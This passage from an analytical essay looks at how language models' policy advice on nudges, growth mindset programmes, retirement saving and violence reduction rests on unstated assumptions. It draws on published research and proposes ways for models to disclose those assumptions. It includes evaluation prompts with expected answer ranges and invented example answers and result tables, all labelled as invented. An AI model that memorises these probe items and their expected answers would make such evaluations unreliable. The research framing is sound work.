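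The journal studies show signs of selective publication. In nine of the 26 papers, the strongest result cleared the significance threshold by less than one standard error, while in only two papers it fell short by less than one standard error. The less precise journal studies also reported larger effects, which was not the case in the nudge units' trials. The working paper concluded that selective publication could account for the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4. The final version attributes about 70 percent of the gap, or 5.1 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly wrote to them.

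### How an adviser inherits the larger figure

People who know the published research seem to expect its average effect in settings where it doesn't apply. DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the nudge units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual figure. People who ran nudges professionally were much closer, at 1.95.

A language model could make the same mistake, because researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers. Textbooks, press reports and consultants' brochures also keep repeating the published successes for longer. Even careful summaries can pass on a wrong number. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues presents 6.4 as a corrected figure for the nudge units, but it is a corrected version of the journals' 8.7.

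But a model's training text may also include the corrections, and Vivalt found current models' forecasts of new economics trials fairly well calibrated. An adviser's client can check by asking the model, in separate sessions, to forecast the effect of the same intervention in a small trial published in a journal and in a government mailing to 20,000 people. The forecast for the journal trial should be higher, because journals select for large results. If both forecasts are the same, at about 9 points, the model is probably applying the journals' average to everything.

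New studies raise the same problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write weekly energy-saving suggestions for students in Beijing. Compared with ordinary text feedback, the personalised messages cut electricity use by 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room a day and raised the saving rate by 18.3 percentage points. Letters comparing more than 600,000 American households with their neighbours had cut consumption by about 2 percent. Personalised advice may well be better, and a five-week trial in a dormitory differs from one based on households' regular bills. But the electricity results come from 169 students split between three groups, and a trial that small can detect only a large effect, so an adviser should expect a smaller one elsewhere.

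### The objection that the average is meaningless

In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientists Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) argue that the average effect both sides are debating has no meaning. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in the Mertens data. The largest food effect, 3.08 SD, came from a cafeteria that served some customers 50 percent more pasta, and those customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told them it involved no nudge. The smallest came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Someone planning a food policy would learn little from an average of the two.

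Invalid studies also distort the averages. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) traces the three largest effects in the journal sample to one supermarket study of organic bananas, which used the previous week's sales as its comparison group. Without that study, the journal sample's average effect falls from 8.7 percentage points to 6.4. DellaVigna and Linos accept the lower figure and note that it is still far above the nudge units' average of 1.4.

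The objection is a good argument against the idea that nudging has a single effect, and Maier and colleagues had themselves written that some nudges might work. It is harder to say how far the objection supports the published effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91 percent of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so an average near zero implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. If most nudges instead do a little good and a few do a lot, explaining the same data would require far fewer unpublished failures, but the data can't show which account is right.

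The nudge units' complete records give some support to the second account, since most of their effects lie between −2 and +8 points. Replication Index also calculates that even under Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 SD. But that average leaves out the nudges that do harm, and a government choosing a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will work. If effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half would average 0.24 even though the other half did harm.

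Knowing that some nudges work better than others helps an adviser only if they can tell beforehand which ones will work. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, that found no reliable way to tell where nudges succeed. Most of those meta-analyses were of poor quality, so the analysis could have missed a real pattern. Defaults are the best candidate for an exception, and Szaszi and colleagues name them as one in their otherwise sceptical letter. Even so, the later review reports that 17 percent of default studies found no effect and 3.5 percent found a negative one. An adviser should therefore start from trials of the same kind of nudge on a similar behaviour, and use a general average only when there are none.

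### Growth mindset programmes

Unlike a default, which leaves people as they are, a growth mindset programme tries to change them. It teaches pupils that ability can grow with effort and good methods, in the hope that they will persist when work gets hard. In effect, it tries to give them a more optimistic malleability assumption about themselves. It raises grades only if pupils adopt that assumption, work differently because of it, and do better as a result.

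The best-known large trial, led by David Yeager and published in *Nature* in 2019, covered about 12,000 pupils in their first year at American public high schools. An online growth mindset course of less than an hour raised the grades of lower-achieving pupils by 0.10 grade points. In England, the Changing Mindsets trial of about 5,000 pupils in 101 primary schools found no extra progress in reading or mathematics. Many teachers in the comparison schools already knew about growth mindset, which may have hidden an effect, but many teachers in a city buying the programme today would know about it too.

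Two reviews published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2023 reached different conclusions. Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne pooled 63 studies and found an average gain of 0.05 SD in achievement, which was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for publication bias. In the studies they rated best, the gain was 0.02 SD. Jeni Burnette and colleagues focused on pupils whom the programme's designers expected to benefit most, in trials that delivered it properly, and found a gain of 0.14 SD. The estimates differ partly because they cover different groups of pupils and trials. A school system planning to teach every pupil needs the overall average, while one planning to reach only struggling pupils can use the higher figure, as long as someone chose that group before seeing the results.

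An improvement of a tenth of a grade point may be an excellent result for an hour online, so the small effect isn't a reason to reject the programme. It does count against advice that relies on the programme to close large gaps between pupils. As with therapy in Liberia, the finding doesn't show whether any disposition changed.

### Individuals and systems

Small effects have led some behavioural scientists to question their field's priorities. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites the psychologist Nick Chater among those with growing doubts. He and the economist George Loewenstein set out the argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, which first appeared in 2022. An "i-frame" approach treats a problem such as obesity or climate change as a matter of individuals making poor choices within a given system, while an "s-frame" approach focuses on the taxes, laws and institutions that make up that system.

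Chater and Loewenstein, who had both worked on nudges, argue that interventions aimed at individuals have achieved little and have drawn attention and political support away from reforms that would achieve more. They add that companies that stand to lose from regulation encourage this focus on individuals. The oil company BP, for instance, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. On this account, a nudge with a small benefit can do net harm if it delays a tax or a law.

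To show that nudges are harmful, and not just small in effect, requires evidence that they displace other policies, and some exists. In experiments published by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein in 2019, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a green-energy default. The drop disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. An adviser who states a nudge's expected effect may therefore prevent part of the harm that Chater and Loewenstein fear. However, the experiments don't show that any government dropped a tax because it had a nudge.

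Sunstein has replied that critics often assert this kind of displacement without showing it, and that governments can use both sorts of policy. A nudge and a tax may also work better together. The categories also overlap. Automatic enrolment is a nudge for the employee, but Parliament changed the system when it required British employers to provide it. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, want to keep working with individuals, but by strengthening their abilities instead of steering their choices.

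Hardaker and colleagues side with the critics on climate, where they consider incentives and attention to structural constraints more promising than stand-alone interventions on citizens. Their own data can't show that incentives work better, because the data include none. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers incentives, nudges and training, but its average effect of 0.06 SD after correction pools all three, so it doesn't rank them either. Whichever side is right, a model can mislead a user by leaving out options. If it lists only letters, lessons and apps, an accurate forecast for each won't reveal that it omitted a tax, so the user has to ask for policies that change prices and rules as well.

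### An audit of advice on retirement saving

Suppose a company has a pension plan that staff must sign up for, and wants at least 45 percent of its recent hires in the plan within a year. A model recommends a personalised reminder letter at $4 per employee and advises that automatic enrolment is unnecessary. In a separate session, it forecasts that the letter will raise participation by about 9 percentage points. The company would pay up to $150 for each extra member. The target, the prices and the model's answers are invented, but the figures in the next table come from real studies.

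| What the advice assumes | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of staff join unprompted | 37% | The corporation studied by Beshears and colleagues |
| Others want to save more but put it off | 24% planned to, 3% did | A survey at another employer, also from Beshears and colleagues |
| A letter gets many of them to join | 8.7 points | Journal average, DellaVigna and Linos |
| Those who join will stay | None for letters | Inertia makes it likely |
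| The letter works equally well on everyone | None | Unlikely for staff with no wish to save |
| Automatic enrolment isn't needed | It adds 49 points | Beshears and colleagues |

The survey supports the idea that some staff need only a prompt. It also suggests that a letter would have a limited effect, because most employees had no plan to save more soon. The figure in the third row matters most, and replacing it changes the advice.

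| | Journal average | Nudge-unit average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of the letter (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Participation after the letter | 45.7% | 38.4% |
| Cost per extra member | $46 | $286 |
| Reaches the 45% target? | Yes | No |
| Costs less than $150 per extra member? | Yes | No |

If the company uses the nudge-unit average, it should drop the letter and switch to automatic enrolment, which raised participation to 86 percent at the corporation in the study. The case for automatic enrolment doesn't depend on either average, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults from both. The case for the letter was fragile even without the government trials, since removing the banana study lowers the journal average to 6.4 points and predicted participation to 43.4 percent, which is below the target.

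The conclusion about cost is less certain than the one about the target. The nudge units' average can also be read as an 8 percent increase over the comparison group, and 8 percent of 37 is about 3 points. Participation would then reach only 40 percent, but each extra member would cost about $135, just inside the company's limit. An email at five cents (another invented figure) would cost less than $4 per extra member even if it raised participation by only 1.4 points, so a company that can't change its default this year should still send one.

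A closer comparison would be better than any of these averages. One of the nudge units' trials tested an email that encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in their savings plan. The company would learn more from a handful of trials like this than from 126 trials that also cover sewer bills and missed appointments.

The target is worth questioning, because the company presumably cares about how much its staff will have to live on in retirement. Beshears and colleagues found that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of pay, far less than its effect on participation suggests. If the aim is a comfortable retirement, the company also has to consider how much it contributes and what happens to the money when people change jobs.

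## Worked case: the decline of violence

People often appeal to six centuries of European history when they argue about what a city can do with violent men, although nobody can run a trial on that history. The argument "Violence has fallen enormously, so people can change" combines a claim that violence has declined, an unstated claim about why, and a conclusion about how changeable people are. An adviser can be right about the decline but wrong about its cause and about how changeable people are.

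Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* makes the best-known case that violence has declined. It covers homicide, war, torture, slavery and the smacking of children. The evidence for a decline is much stronger for homicide than for war, so the two need separate treatment.

### Homicide since the Middle Ages

In 1278, royal judges recorded 145 homicides in London from the previous twenty-five years. The city had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants, so its homicide rate was about 15 per 100,000 people a year. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 such local estimates from across Europe with modern national statistics. The average rate was 41 in the fifteenth century, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth.

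The decline started at different times in different regions, as these rates per 100,000 show.

| Period | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thirteenth and fourteenth centuries | 23 | | 56 |
| Sixteenth century | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

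Several of the early Italian figures come from fewer than five local estimates. Some historians also object to comparing killings across eight centuries, because an insult or a knife fight meant something different in 1300. But the known errors are too small to produce a decline of this size. Rates based on trials even understate medieval violence, and therefore the decline, because early courts tried only some killers, possibly as few as a tenth in Amsterdam.

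Better medicine has the opposite effect, since many people who once died of infected wounds would survive today. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about a quarter of homicide victims died immediately. If the same was true in the fifteenth century, and modern doctors could have saved all the other victims, the homicide rate would have been about 10 instead of 41, which is still seven times the twentieth-century average.

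Most of the decline came from fewer fights between men in public. Up to the sixteenth century, the overall rate was roughly 30 and women made up about 7 percent of victims. In the eighteenth century, the rate was roughly 3 and women made up 27 percent. On these figures, killings of men fell by about 92 percent and killings of women by about 61 percent.

The decline has also reversed at times. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner describes a rise in violent crime across the Western world from about 1960 to 1990, again mainly among men in public places.

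### How fast the rate can move

Recent American figures show larger changes within a few years. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the murder rate rose from 5.0 per 100,000 in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, an increase of 32 percent. It was still 6.6 in 2022, then fell to 4.1 in 2025, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. Preliminary figures for the first half of 2026 show that the number of murders fell a further 23 percent.

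Chance can't explain swings this large. At a rate of 5.0 per 100,000, the United States has about 16,500 murders a year. If murders were independent events, the total would typically vary by its square root, about 130, or less than 1 percent. Murders cluster, because one shooting can provoke another, but not nearly enough to cause these swings.

The swings in the murder rate are also too fast for most theories of changed character to explain. Nearly the same people lived in the United States in 2019, 2020 and 2025, so something in their circumstances probably moved the rate, though nobody knows exactly what. Lopez and Boxerman (2026) find no single or easy explanation in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, a report for the Council on Criminal Justice. The council's president, quoted in News From The States' *Crime continues historic decline, homicide rates approach century lows*, thinks local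 programmes matter but that the consistency of the fall suggests much broader forces also have a large effect.

In Lopez and Boxerman's sample of 30 cities, homicide was 18 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. A city that launched a therapy programme in 2025 might have seen the same drop without it, so the drop alone doesn't show that the programme worked.

Homicide is also an imperfect measure of violence. In the same period, aggravated assault in the sampled cities fell by only 2 percent, and reported domestic violence rose by 8 percent. Part of the recent fall in homicide may therefore be because a smaller share of attacks are fatal. A user who reads that "violence has halved" needs to know which kind of violence was measured.

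### Why a long peace may prove little

As evidence that war has declined, Pinker notes that the great powers have not fought one another since the Korean War ended in 1953, and that Western European countries have started no new wars since 1945, after starting about two a year for six centuries. *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) puts the worldwide rate of death in war at almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. The paper predates the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine.

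The statistical objection is that most war deaths come from a few enormous wars, so decades without one are poor evidence that the risk has changed. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) analysed 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least 500,000 people came about every 24 years on average. Those that killed at least 5 million were only about four times as rare, coming about every 93 years.

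Suppose that the yearly risk of a war killing at least 5 million people never changes, and that such wars occur independently of one another. The chance of going t years without one is then e^(−t/93), which is 52 percent for the sixty years that Cirillo and Taleb consider. The chance would be 72 percent if the risk had halved, and 100 percent if such wars had become impossible. Sixty years without such a war are therefore only 1.4 times as probable under a halved risk as under an unchanged one, and only 1.9 times as probable under no risk at all. Someone who was undecided beforehand about whether the risk had fallen should still be fairly undecided.

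Cirillo and Taleb claim too much when they write in their abstract that their results are "at variance" with the idea of declining violence. Later in the paper they say, more accurately, that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change. They argue more convincingly that the worst possible war has probably not happened yet, so the average of past wars understates how deadly wars are. They estimate that the true average death toll of large conflicts, adjusted to today's population, is about twice the recorded one.

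Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar conclusion from 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A model with a constant risk of war fits the data well. He explains in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, published in Nautilus, that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the timing and size of wars alone could show that something had changed. Data on who fought, where and why might reveal a change sooner. The follow-up chapter *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) also raises the possibility that some trends have made war less likely while others have made it more likely, cancelling each other out.

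The political scientist Bear Braumoeller goes further and argues that no measure shows a long-term decline. In *Only the Dead* (2019), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he finds that the typical rate at which conflicts begin quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, excluding the two world wars, and then fell by more than half. That would leave the rate at somewhat less than twice its 1815 level.

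This dispute is partly about what to count. According to National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, Pinker uses war deaths per head of population, which lets him compare very different periods and states of different sizes, but Braumoeller disputes that this is the best measure of how warlike a state is. A war that killed a million people in 1800, when the world had a billion, killed 100 in every 100,000, while the same war today would kill about 12. An individual's risk of dying would be much lower, but governments would be no less willing to fight.

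In his 2013 article, published before all three critiques, Pinker concedes that nobody can be certain the decline isn't a fluke, and that "only time will tell". The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published a review of Braumoeller's book in which the reviewer defends Pinker, arguing that Braumoeller attacks the idea of a steady decline over centuries, whereas Pinker describes a jagged, reversible one that happened mostly after 1945. The reviewer still finds Braumoeller fairly convincing on how often conflicts begin. A careful adviser would treat the decline in European homicide as established and a lower risk of large wars as possible.

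### Why homicide fell

The most familiar explanation is that courts and governments punish attackers, which removes much of the gain from attacking. Pinker adds that potential victims then have less reason to strike first or take revenge. But the idea that more force brings less violence doesn't fit the history well. Eisner cites early Italian cities that had one police officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants but did not suppress everyday violence. In the Low Countries, homicide fell without a strong central state. The decline seems to follow trust in institutions more closely than their power to coerce, perhaps because people who trust a court take their quarrels there.

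Trade may also have helped, by making it more worthwhile to buy things than to plunder them and by making other people more valuable alive than dead. Changing norms, especially about honour, may have helped too. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled the killing an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine and went on to live a respectable life. Such killings became rarer as insults came to matter less.

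The German sociologist Norbert Elias combined several of these causes in *The Civilizing Process*, which he developed in the 1930s. In his account, kings took control of violence, and warrior nobles became courtiers who got ahead through manners and planning. Meanwhile, trade made people depend on more strangers. Both changes rewarded people who could restrain themselves, and over generations external control turned into habitual self-control, first among the nobility and then in the rest of society. Eisner finds that violence fell disproportionately among elites, as Elias's theory predicts. But nobody can measure how much self-control people had in 1500, and Eisner warns that historians have mostly fitted their explanations to the trend after seeing it.

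Demographic change can't explain the whole decline. Suppose young men make up 15 percent of a population and kill at ten times the rate of everyone else. Cutting their share to 10 percent would lower the overall homicide rate by 19 percent, and removing them entirely would lower it by 57 percent. The European homicide rate fell by more than 90 percent. Chance is a plausible explanation for a quiet period between large wars, but not for a decline shared by hundreds of homicide estimates.

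| Explanation | Policy it favours | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| States and courts | Predictable penalties, and courts that people trust | Violence falls soon after courts open and returns if they close |
| Trade | Jobs and open markets | Among places with similar courts, violence falls first where trade grows |
| Norms about honour | Mediation, and respected locals who discourage revenge | Insults continue, but fewer lead to fights, with no change in enforcement |
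| Greater self-control | Schooling, early childhood programmes, perhaps therapy | People raised under stable institutions stay peaceful when those institutions fail |
| Demography | Planning for the size of each generation | Rates within each age group stay the same |
| Chance | Precautions against the worst case | A model with constant risk fits the record |

Even a correct explanation of why violence declined is a weak guide to what to fund now. Courts may have done more than anything else to end private revenge in Europe, but a modern city already has courts, and another $10 million for them might achieve very little.

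### A fixed nature and changed behaviour

Pinker thinks violence has declined while human nature has stayed largely the same, a position he took earlier in the blank slate dispute. In his 2013 article he lists motives that lead to violence (exploitation, dominance, revenge and ideology) and faculties that restrain it (self-control, empathy, the moral sense and reason). Evolution can't have altered them much in the two generations since 1945. But their relative influence can change, because different circumstances bring out different ones.

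Pinker compares violence to a fear of snakes, which a person can be born with and never feel if no snake appears. Someone who leads an orderly life, free from grave threats and insults, may never feel the urge to attack anyone. He contrasts this with a "hydraulic" view, in which the urge to hurt someone builds up like hunger until it finds an outlet. If that view were right, any peace would be temporary.

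On this account, behaviour responds strongly to circumstances while the underlying motives stay the same. Elias's account of the same decline requires lasting changes in personality. Braumoeller doubts that war has declined and attributes peaceful periods to international orders such as the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, according to a summary of *Only the dead* (2019). This explanation, like the first, relies on circumstances. A user therefore cannot tell from a model's belief that violence has declined whether it assumes that dispositions can change, and has to ask about each separately.

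### Prompts for this case

The first three prompts below cover whether violence fell, why, and how much depends on circumstances. The last is a request for policy advice. Each prompt needs its own session and repeated runs.

> A. How many homicides per 100,000 people did England have per year around 1300, and how many around 2000? Give a best estimate and a range for each. Then give the probability that a war killing at least 5 million people is less likely in an average year now than in 1900.
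>
> B. Homicide in England fell greatly between 1300 and 1900. Divide 100 points among these causes by how much of the fall each explains: courts and government, trade, norms about honour, greater self-control, fewer young men, errors in the records, other.
>
> C. Suppose the police and courts of a peaceful European city closed for a year while everything else kept working. By what factor would the homicide rate change?
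>
> D. A city has $10 million to reduce violence over the next five years. What percentage should it spend on patrols and penalties, on therapy for people at high risk, on changes to streets and buildings, and on anything else? Explain why.

For prompt A, Eisner's data suggest roughly 15 to 25 for 1300 and between 1 and 2 for 2000. A probability near 100 percent for the war question would need support beyond the long peace, such as an argument about nuclear deterrence. The points in prompt B are rough because the causes depend on one another. For example, trade is hard to sustain without courts.

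Prompt C separates Elias's view from Pinker's better than a question about human nature would. An answer of 1.2 seems to reflect an assumption that restraint has become a lasting habit, or that neighbours would enforce the peace themselves. An answer of 10 reflects an assumption that peaceful behaviour depends heavily on the police and courts. If a model answers 10 but gives self-control 70 points in prompt B, its answers conflict, and the city shouldn't rely on either.

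### From "violence fell" to "people can be reformed"

Here is a constructed answer to prompt D:

> European homicide rates have fallen by more than 90% since the Middle Ages. Violent people can clearly be reformed, so the city should spend most of its money on therapy.

The conclusion depends on four premises, of which the answer states only the first:

1. Homicide has fallen greatly.
2. It fell because people's dispositions changed.
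3. A programme can achieve in months what took generations.
4. It can do so in the men most likely to shoot someone.

Eisner's figures support the first premise. The second is still disputed, since Elias's theory requires it and Pinker's doesn't. Neither theory supports the third. Even if Elias is right, he describes people growing up under increasingly stable institutions over centuries, not people changing during eight weeks of therapy. As for the fourth, Elias set out to explain changes in a population's average self-control, not differences between individuals. A country's homicide rate can fall greatly while its few hundred most violent men remain as hard to change as before.

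The advice may still be right. In the Liberian trial, therapy reduced antisocial behaviour among high-risk men for ten years, which is direct evidence about a short programme for men of this kind. A model that cited the trial could make a much better argument without appealing to evidence from the Middle Ages or claiming that the men's character had changed.

### From "human nature is fixed" to "only force works"

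A second constructed answer reaches the opposite recommendation:

> Human nature has not changed in thousands of years. Violent men understand only force, so the city should spend its money on patrols and longer sentences.

This answer also needs four premises:

1. Human nature has not changed.
2. A violent man's dispositions therefore can't change.
3. If they can't, only a change in his circumstances will alter his behaviour.
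4. Force is the only change in circumstances that works.

Pinker would mostly accept the first premise, but the second doesn't follow from it. "Human nature" refers to faculties that people share, including self-control and the ability to learn, whereas a disposition belongs to one person. An impulsive man can become less impulsive without any change in human nature. The third premise is reasonable if the second is true.

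The fourth is false as a general claim. Pinker's list of what has reduced violence begins with government, but it also includes trade, mediation by international organisations, and formal reconciliation between enemies. Better street lighting changes people's circumstances without force. The heavily policed Italian cities also give reason to doubt that more force reliably reduces violence. It is quite plausible that penalties are one of the things that work, but to act on this weaker conclusion, the city would need to estimate how much its patrols would reduce violence.

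### Detecting the missing premise

A reader can find the gap in an answer by marking each sentence as a claim about the trend, its cause, how changeable people are, or what to do. In both constructed answers, no sentence connects the opening claim to the men the city wants to influence. But a model may omit a premise for brevity, so the researcher should also test whether its advice depends on that premise.

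To do this, the researcher adds a short paragraph before prompt D and compares the average recommendations over many runs. The results below are invented.

| Paragraph added | Therapy | Patrols and penalties |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 40% |
| Deaths from smallpox fell to zero | 31% | 39% |
| Homicide has fallen greatly since 1300 | 44% | 28% |
| The same, but assume courts caused the fall and dispositions stayed the same | 43% | 29% |
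| Human nature has not changed | 18% | 57% |
| The same, but assume that therapy and street lighting each reduce violence as much per dollar as patrols | 19% | 55% |

The smallpox paragraph shows that good news about the past doesn't by itself raise this model's support for therapy. Good news about homicide raises it by 14 percentage points, and the effect hardly shrinks when the prompt rules out the premise that would justify it. The model also moves money to patrols when told that human nature is fixed, even when the prompt specifies that therapy and lighting are equally effective. If the model had relied on the missing premises, it would have returned most of the way to its original split in both cases.

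The statement about human nature could also act as a political cue, since people who say this may be more likely to want tougher prison sentences. To check, the researcher can attribute the statement to a user who supports shorter sentences. If the model then stops recommending extra money for patrols, it was probably responding to the user's apparent politics.

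## Telling the user what the advice assumes

Inferring a model's assumption from its recommendations takes hundreds of runs, and nobody in a mayor's office will do that before a budget meeting. Users could find the assumption far more easily if the model stated it in the answer. But policy advice can rest on dozens of assumptions, and listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find.

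### Which assumptions to disclose

A workable rule is to tell the user only about the assumptions that could change the recommendation. To find them, the model varies one assumption at a time, recalculating with the lowest and highest values an informed person might defend.

Suppose a model recommends the invented city's $2 million therapy programme because it forecasts that the programme will reduce violence by 12 percent for one year. The city expects 200 incidents and values preventing each one at $100,000, so the benefit is $2.4 million. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

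| Assumption | Range tried | Benefit minus cost | Changes the advice by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 2% to 22% | −$1.6 million to +$2.4 million | Yes |
| Time at full effect | Four months to two years | −$1.2 million to +$2.8 million | Yes |
| Cost of the programme | $1.9 million to $2.2 million | +$0.5 million to +$0.2 million | No |
| Value of an averted incident | $90,000 to $110,000 | +$0.2 million to +$0.6 million | No |

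Small errors can add up. If the programme costs $2.2 million and an averted incident is worth $90,000, the city loses $40,000, although neither change alone would cause a loss. The model should therefore also test unfavourable values together and mention any combination that reverses the advice.

The table leaves out whether therapy makes the men less impulsive, because the first-year benefit is the same either way. That would matter only if it affected how long the benefit lasts.

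The rule works only if the ranges are reasonable. If a model's range wrongly starts at 10 percent, no effect size within it may reverse the advice, and the model would then leave out the assumption. The ranges should therefore come from published trials, or at least from several experts and models, not only from the model giving the advice.

### Forms of disclosure

The shortest way to state an assumption is in a single sentence, such as "This advice assumes that therapy cuts violence by at least 10 percent in its first year." This suits a quick answer or a one-page summary for a minister, where the reader needs to know what to question but won't do any arithmetic.

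When a user is making a budget decision and some evidence exists, a range with its source works well. The model might give a reduction of 12 percent, plausibly between 2 and 22 percent, and label this as its own forecast. The source matters as much as the range, because a reader should trust the same numbers more if they come from a dozen trials in similar cities.

Conditional advice, such as "If you expect a reduction below 10 percent, do not fund it", is useful to someone who has information the model lacks, perhaps from a pilot the city has run. It also means nobody has to defend an estimate of the effect.

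When specialists disagree and the evidence can't settle the matter, the model can present two cases based on different assumptions. It could present a case for therapy that assumes the Liberian results carry over to this city, and a case against it that assumes they don't. This takes more space, and readers may think the two cases are equally well supported.

The model can also ask the user a question when the user has the missing fact ("Has the city tried anything like this before?") or when the answer is a matter of values ("Would you accept more police stops in exchange for faster results?"). Asking the mayor how much therapy reduces violence would be pointless, since the mayor came to the model partly to find that out.

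### The same advice with and without disclosure

Here is a constructed answer about the therapy programme with no disclosure:

> Fund the programme. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a proven way to help violent men change, and at $2 million it is good value.

With disclosure, the answer could be:

> The programme is worth funding if you expect it to cut violent incidents among these men by at least 10 percent in the first year, which is the break-even point on your figures. The estimate behind this advice is 12 percent, which is a model's forecast and not a result from your city. Anything from 2 to 22 percent is plausible, so there is roughly a 40 percent chance that the programme costs more than it is worth. The calculation counts only one year of benefits. In a trial in Liberia, similar therapy still had an effect after ten years. If the full effect lasts two years here, a 5 percent reduction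 is enough. Has the city evaluated any earlier programme for these men?

The recommendation hasn't changed, but the mayor's office can now see what would overturn it. An official who remembers that a similar programme failed in the next city has a reason to mention it. The condition is in the first sentence, so even someone who reads no further will see it. The answer leaves out smaller uncertainties, such as what therapists will charge.

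### The Dutch requirement

The behavioural audit that the Dutch government requires concerns *doenvermogen*, roughly people's capacity to act on what they know. In 2017, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy argued that the government had long overestimated this capacity by expecting people with the right information to act on it. Bovens and Keizer recall in *Doenvermogen* that they recommended a test for any new policy that directly affects citizens, and that the cabinet adopted it. Officials consult a behavioural adviser, carry out the test and write up their findings, according to *Stappenplan Doenvermogentoets* (2025), a flowchart from KCBR, the government's knowledge centre on policy and regulation.

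In practice, officials often skip the test. *Doendenken* (Jacobs, Bogičević and Gruijters, 2025), an evaluation of the requirement, cites a count of 267 legislative proposals that the government had put out for online consultation. Officials had applied the test to 12 percent of them, compared with 69 percent for the test of regulatory burden. Use of the test ranged from 37 percent of proposals at the Ministry of Social Affairs to zero at four ministries, partly because some ministries make little policy aimed at citizens. At the Ministry of Justice and Security, 82 percent of the officials surveyed knew the handbook that contains the requirement reasonably well or better, but the ministry had applied the test to only 3 percent of its proposals.

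Jacobs and colleagues also interviewed 33 people in ministries and public agencies. Some officials treat the test as a formality, done once the policy is finished and the result can no longer change anything. Others take it seriously but can't tell when a policy is manageable enough, because nobody has set a standard. The test can also miss problems. The education ministry carried it out before bringing back a basic grant for students, and the change still had unforeseen side effects that left some students worse off.

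The cabinet replied in a June 2026 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). Each ministry must now write its own strategy so that, within five years, officials consider behaviour as routinely as law and economics. The cabinet will report on progress in early 2027 and review it in late 2028. It declined to set a general standard because citizens and policy fields differ too much. It prefers that officials test beforehand whether people can and will do what a policy requires of them.

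A language model could run a check like this on every answer, so lack of time would no longer be a reason to skip it. But the model could just as easily fall into the same box-ticking by attaching a stock paragraph to a recommendation it had already reached. Asking the model for the assumed effect before asking for advice reduces that risk. If the city can value a programme's benefits, the break-even effect also provides the kind of standard that Dutch officials lack.

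### Developers' written rules

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. Two of them bear on hidden assumptions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

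Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that comes closer to policy advice. Under that passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. For the mayor's question, this seems to favour telling the mayor that the case for therapy depends on an uncertain effect, then leaving the choice to the mayor.

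The February 2025 version was more explicit. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" among its guidelines, the weakest level of rule. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), describes guidelines as defaults that users and developers can override. When OpenAI announced the February version, it mentioned clarifying assumptions alongside understanding the user's goals, which suggests that it mainly meant assumptions about what the user wants. A model could follow such a rule fully by checking which neighbourhoods the mayor meant, without ever stating how much its advice assumes therapy will achieve.

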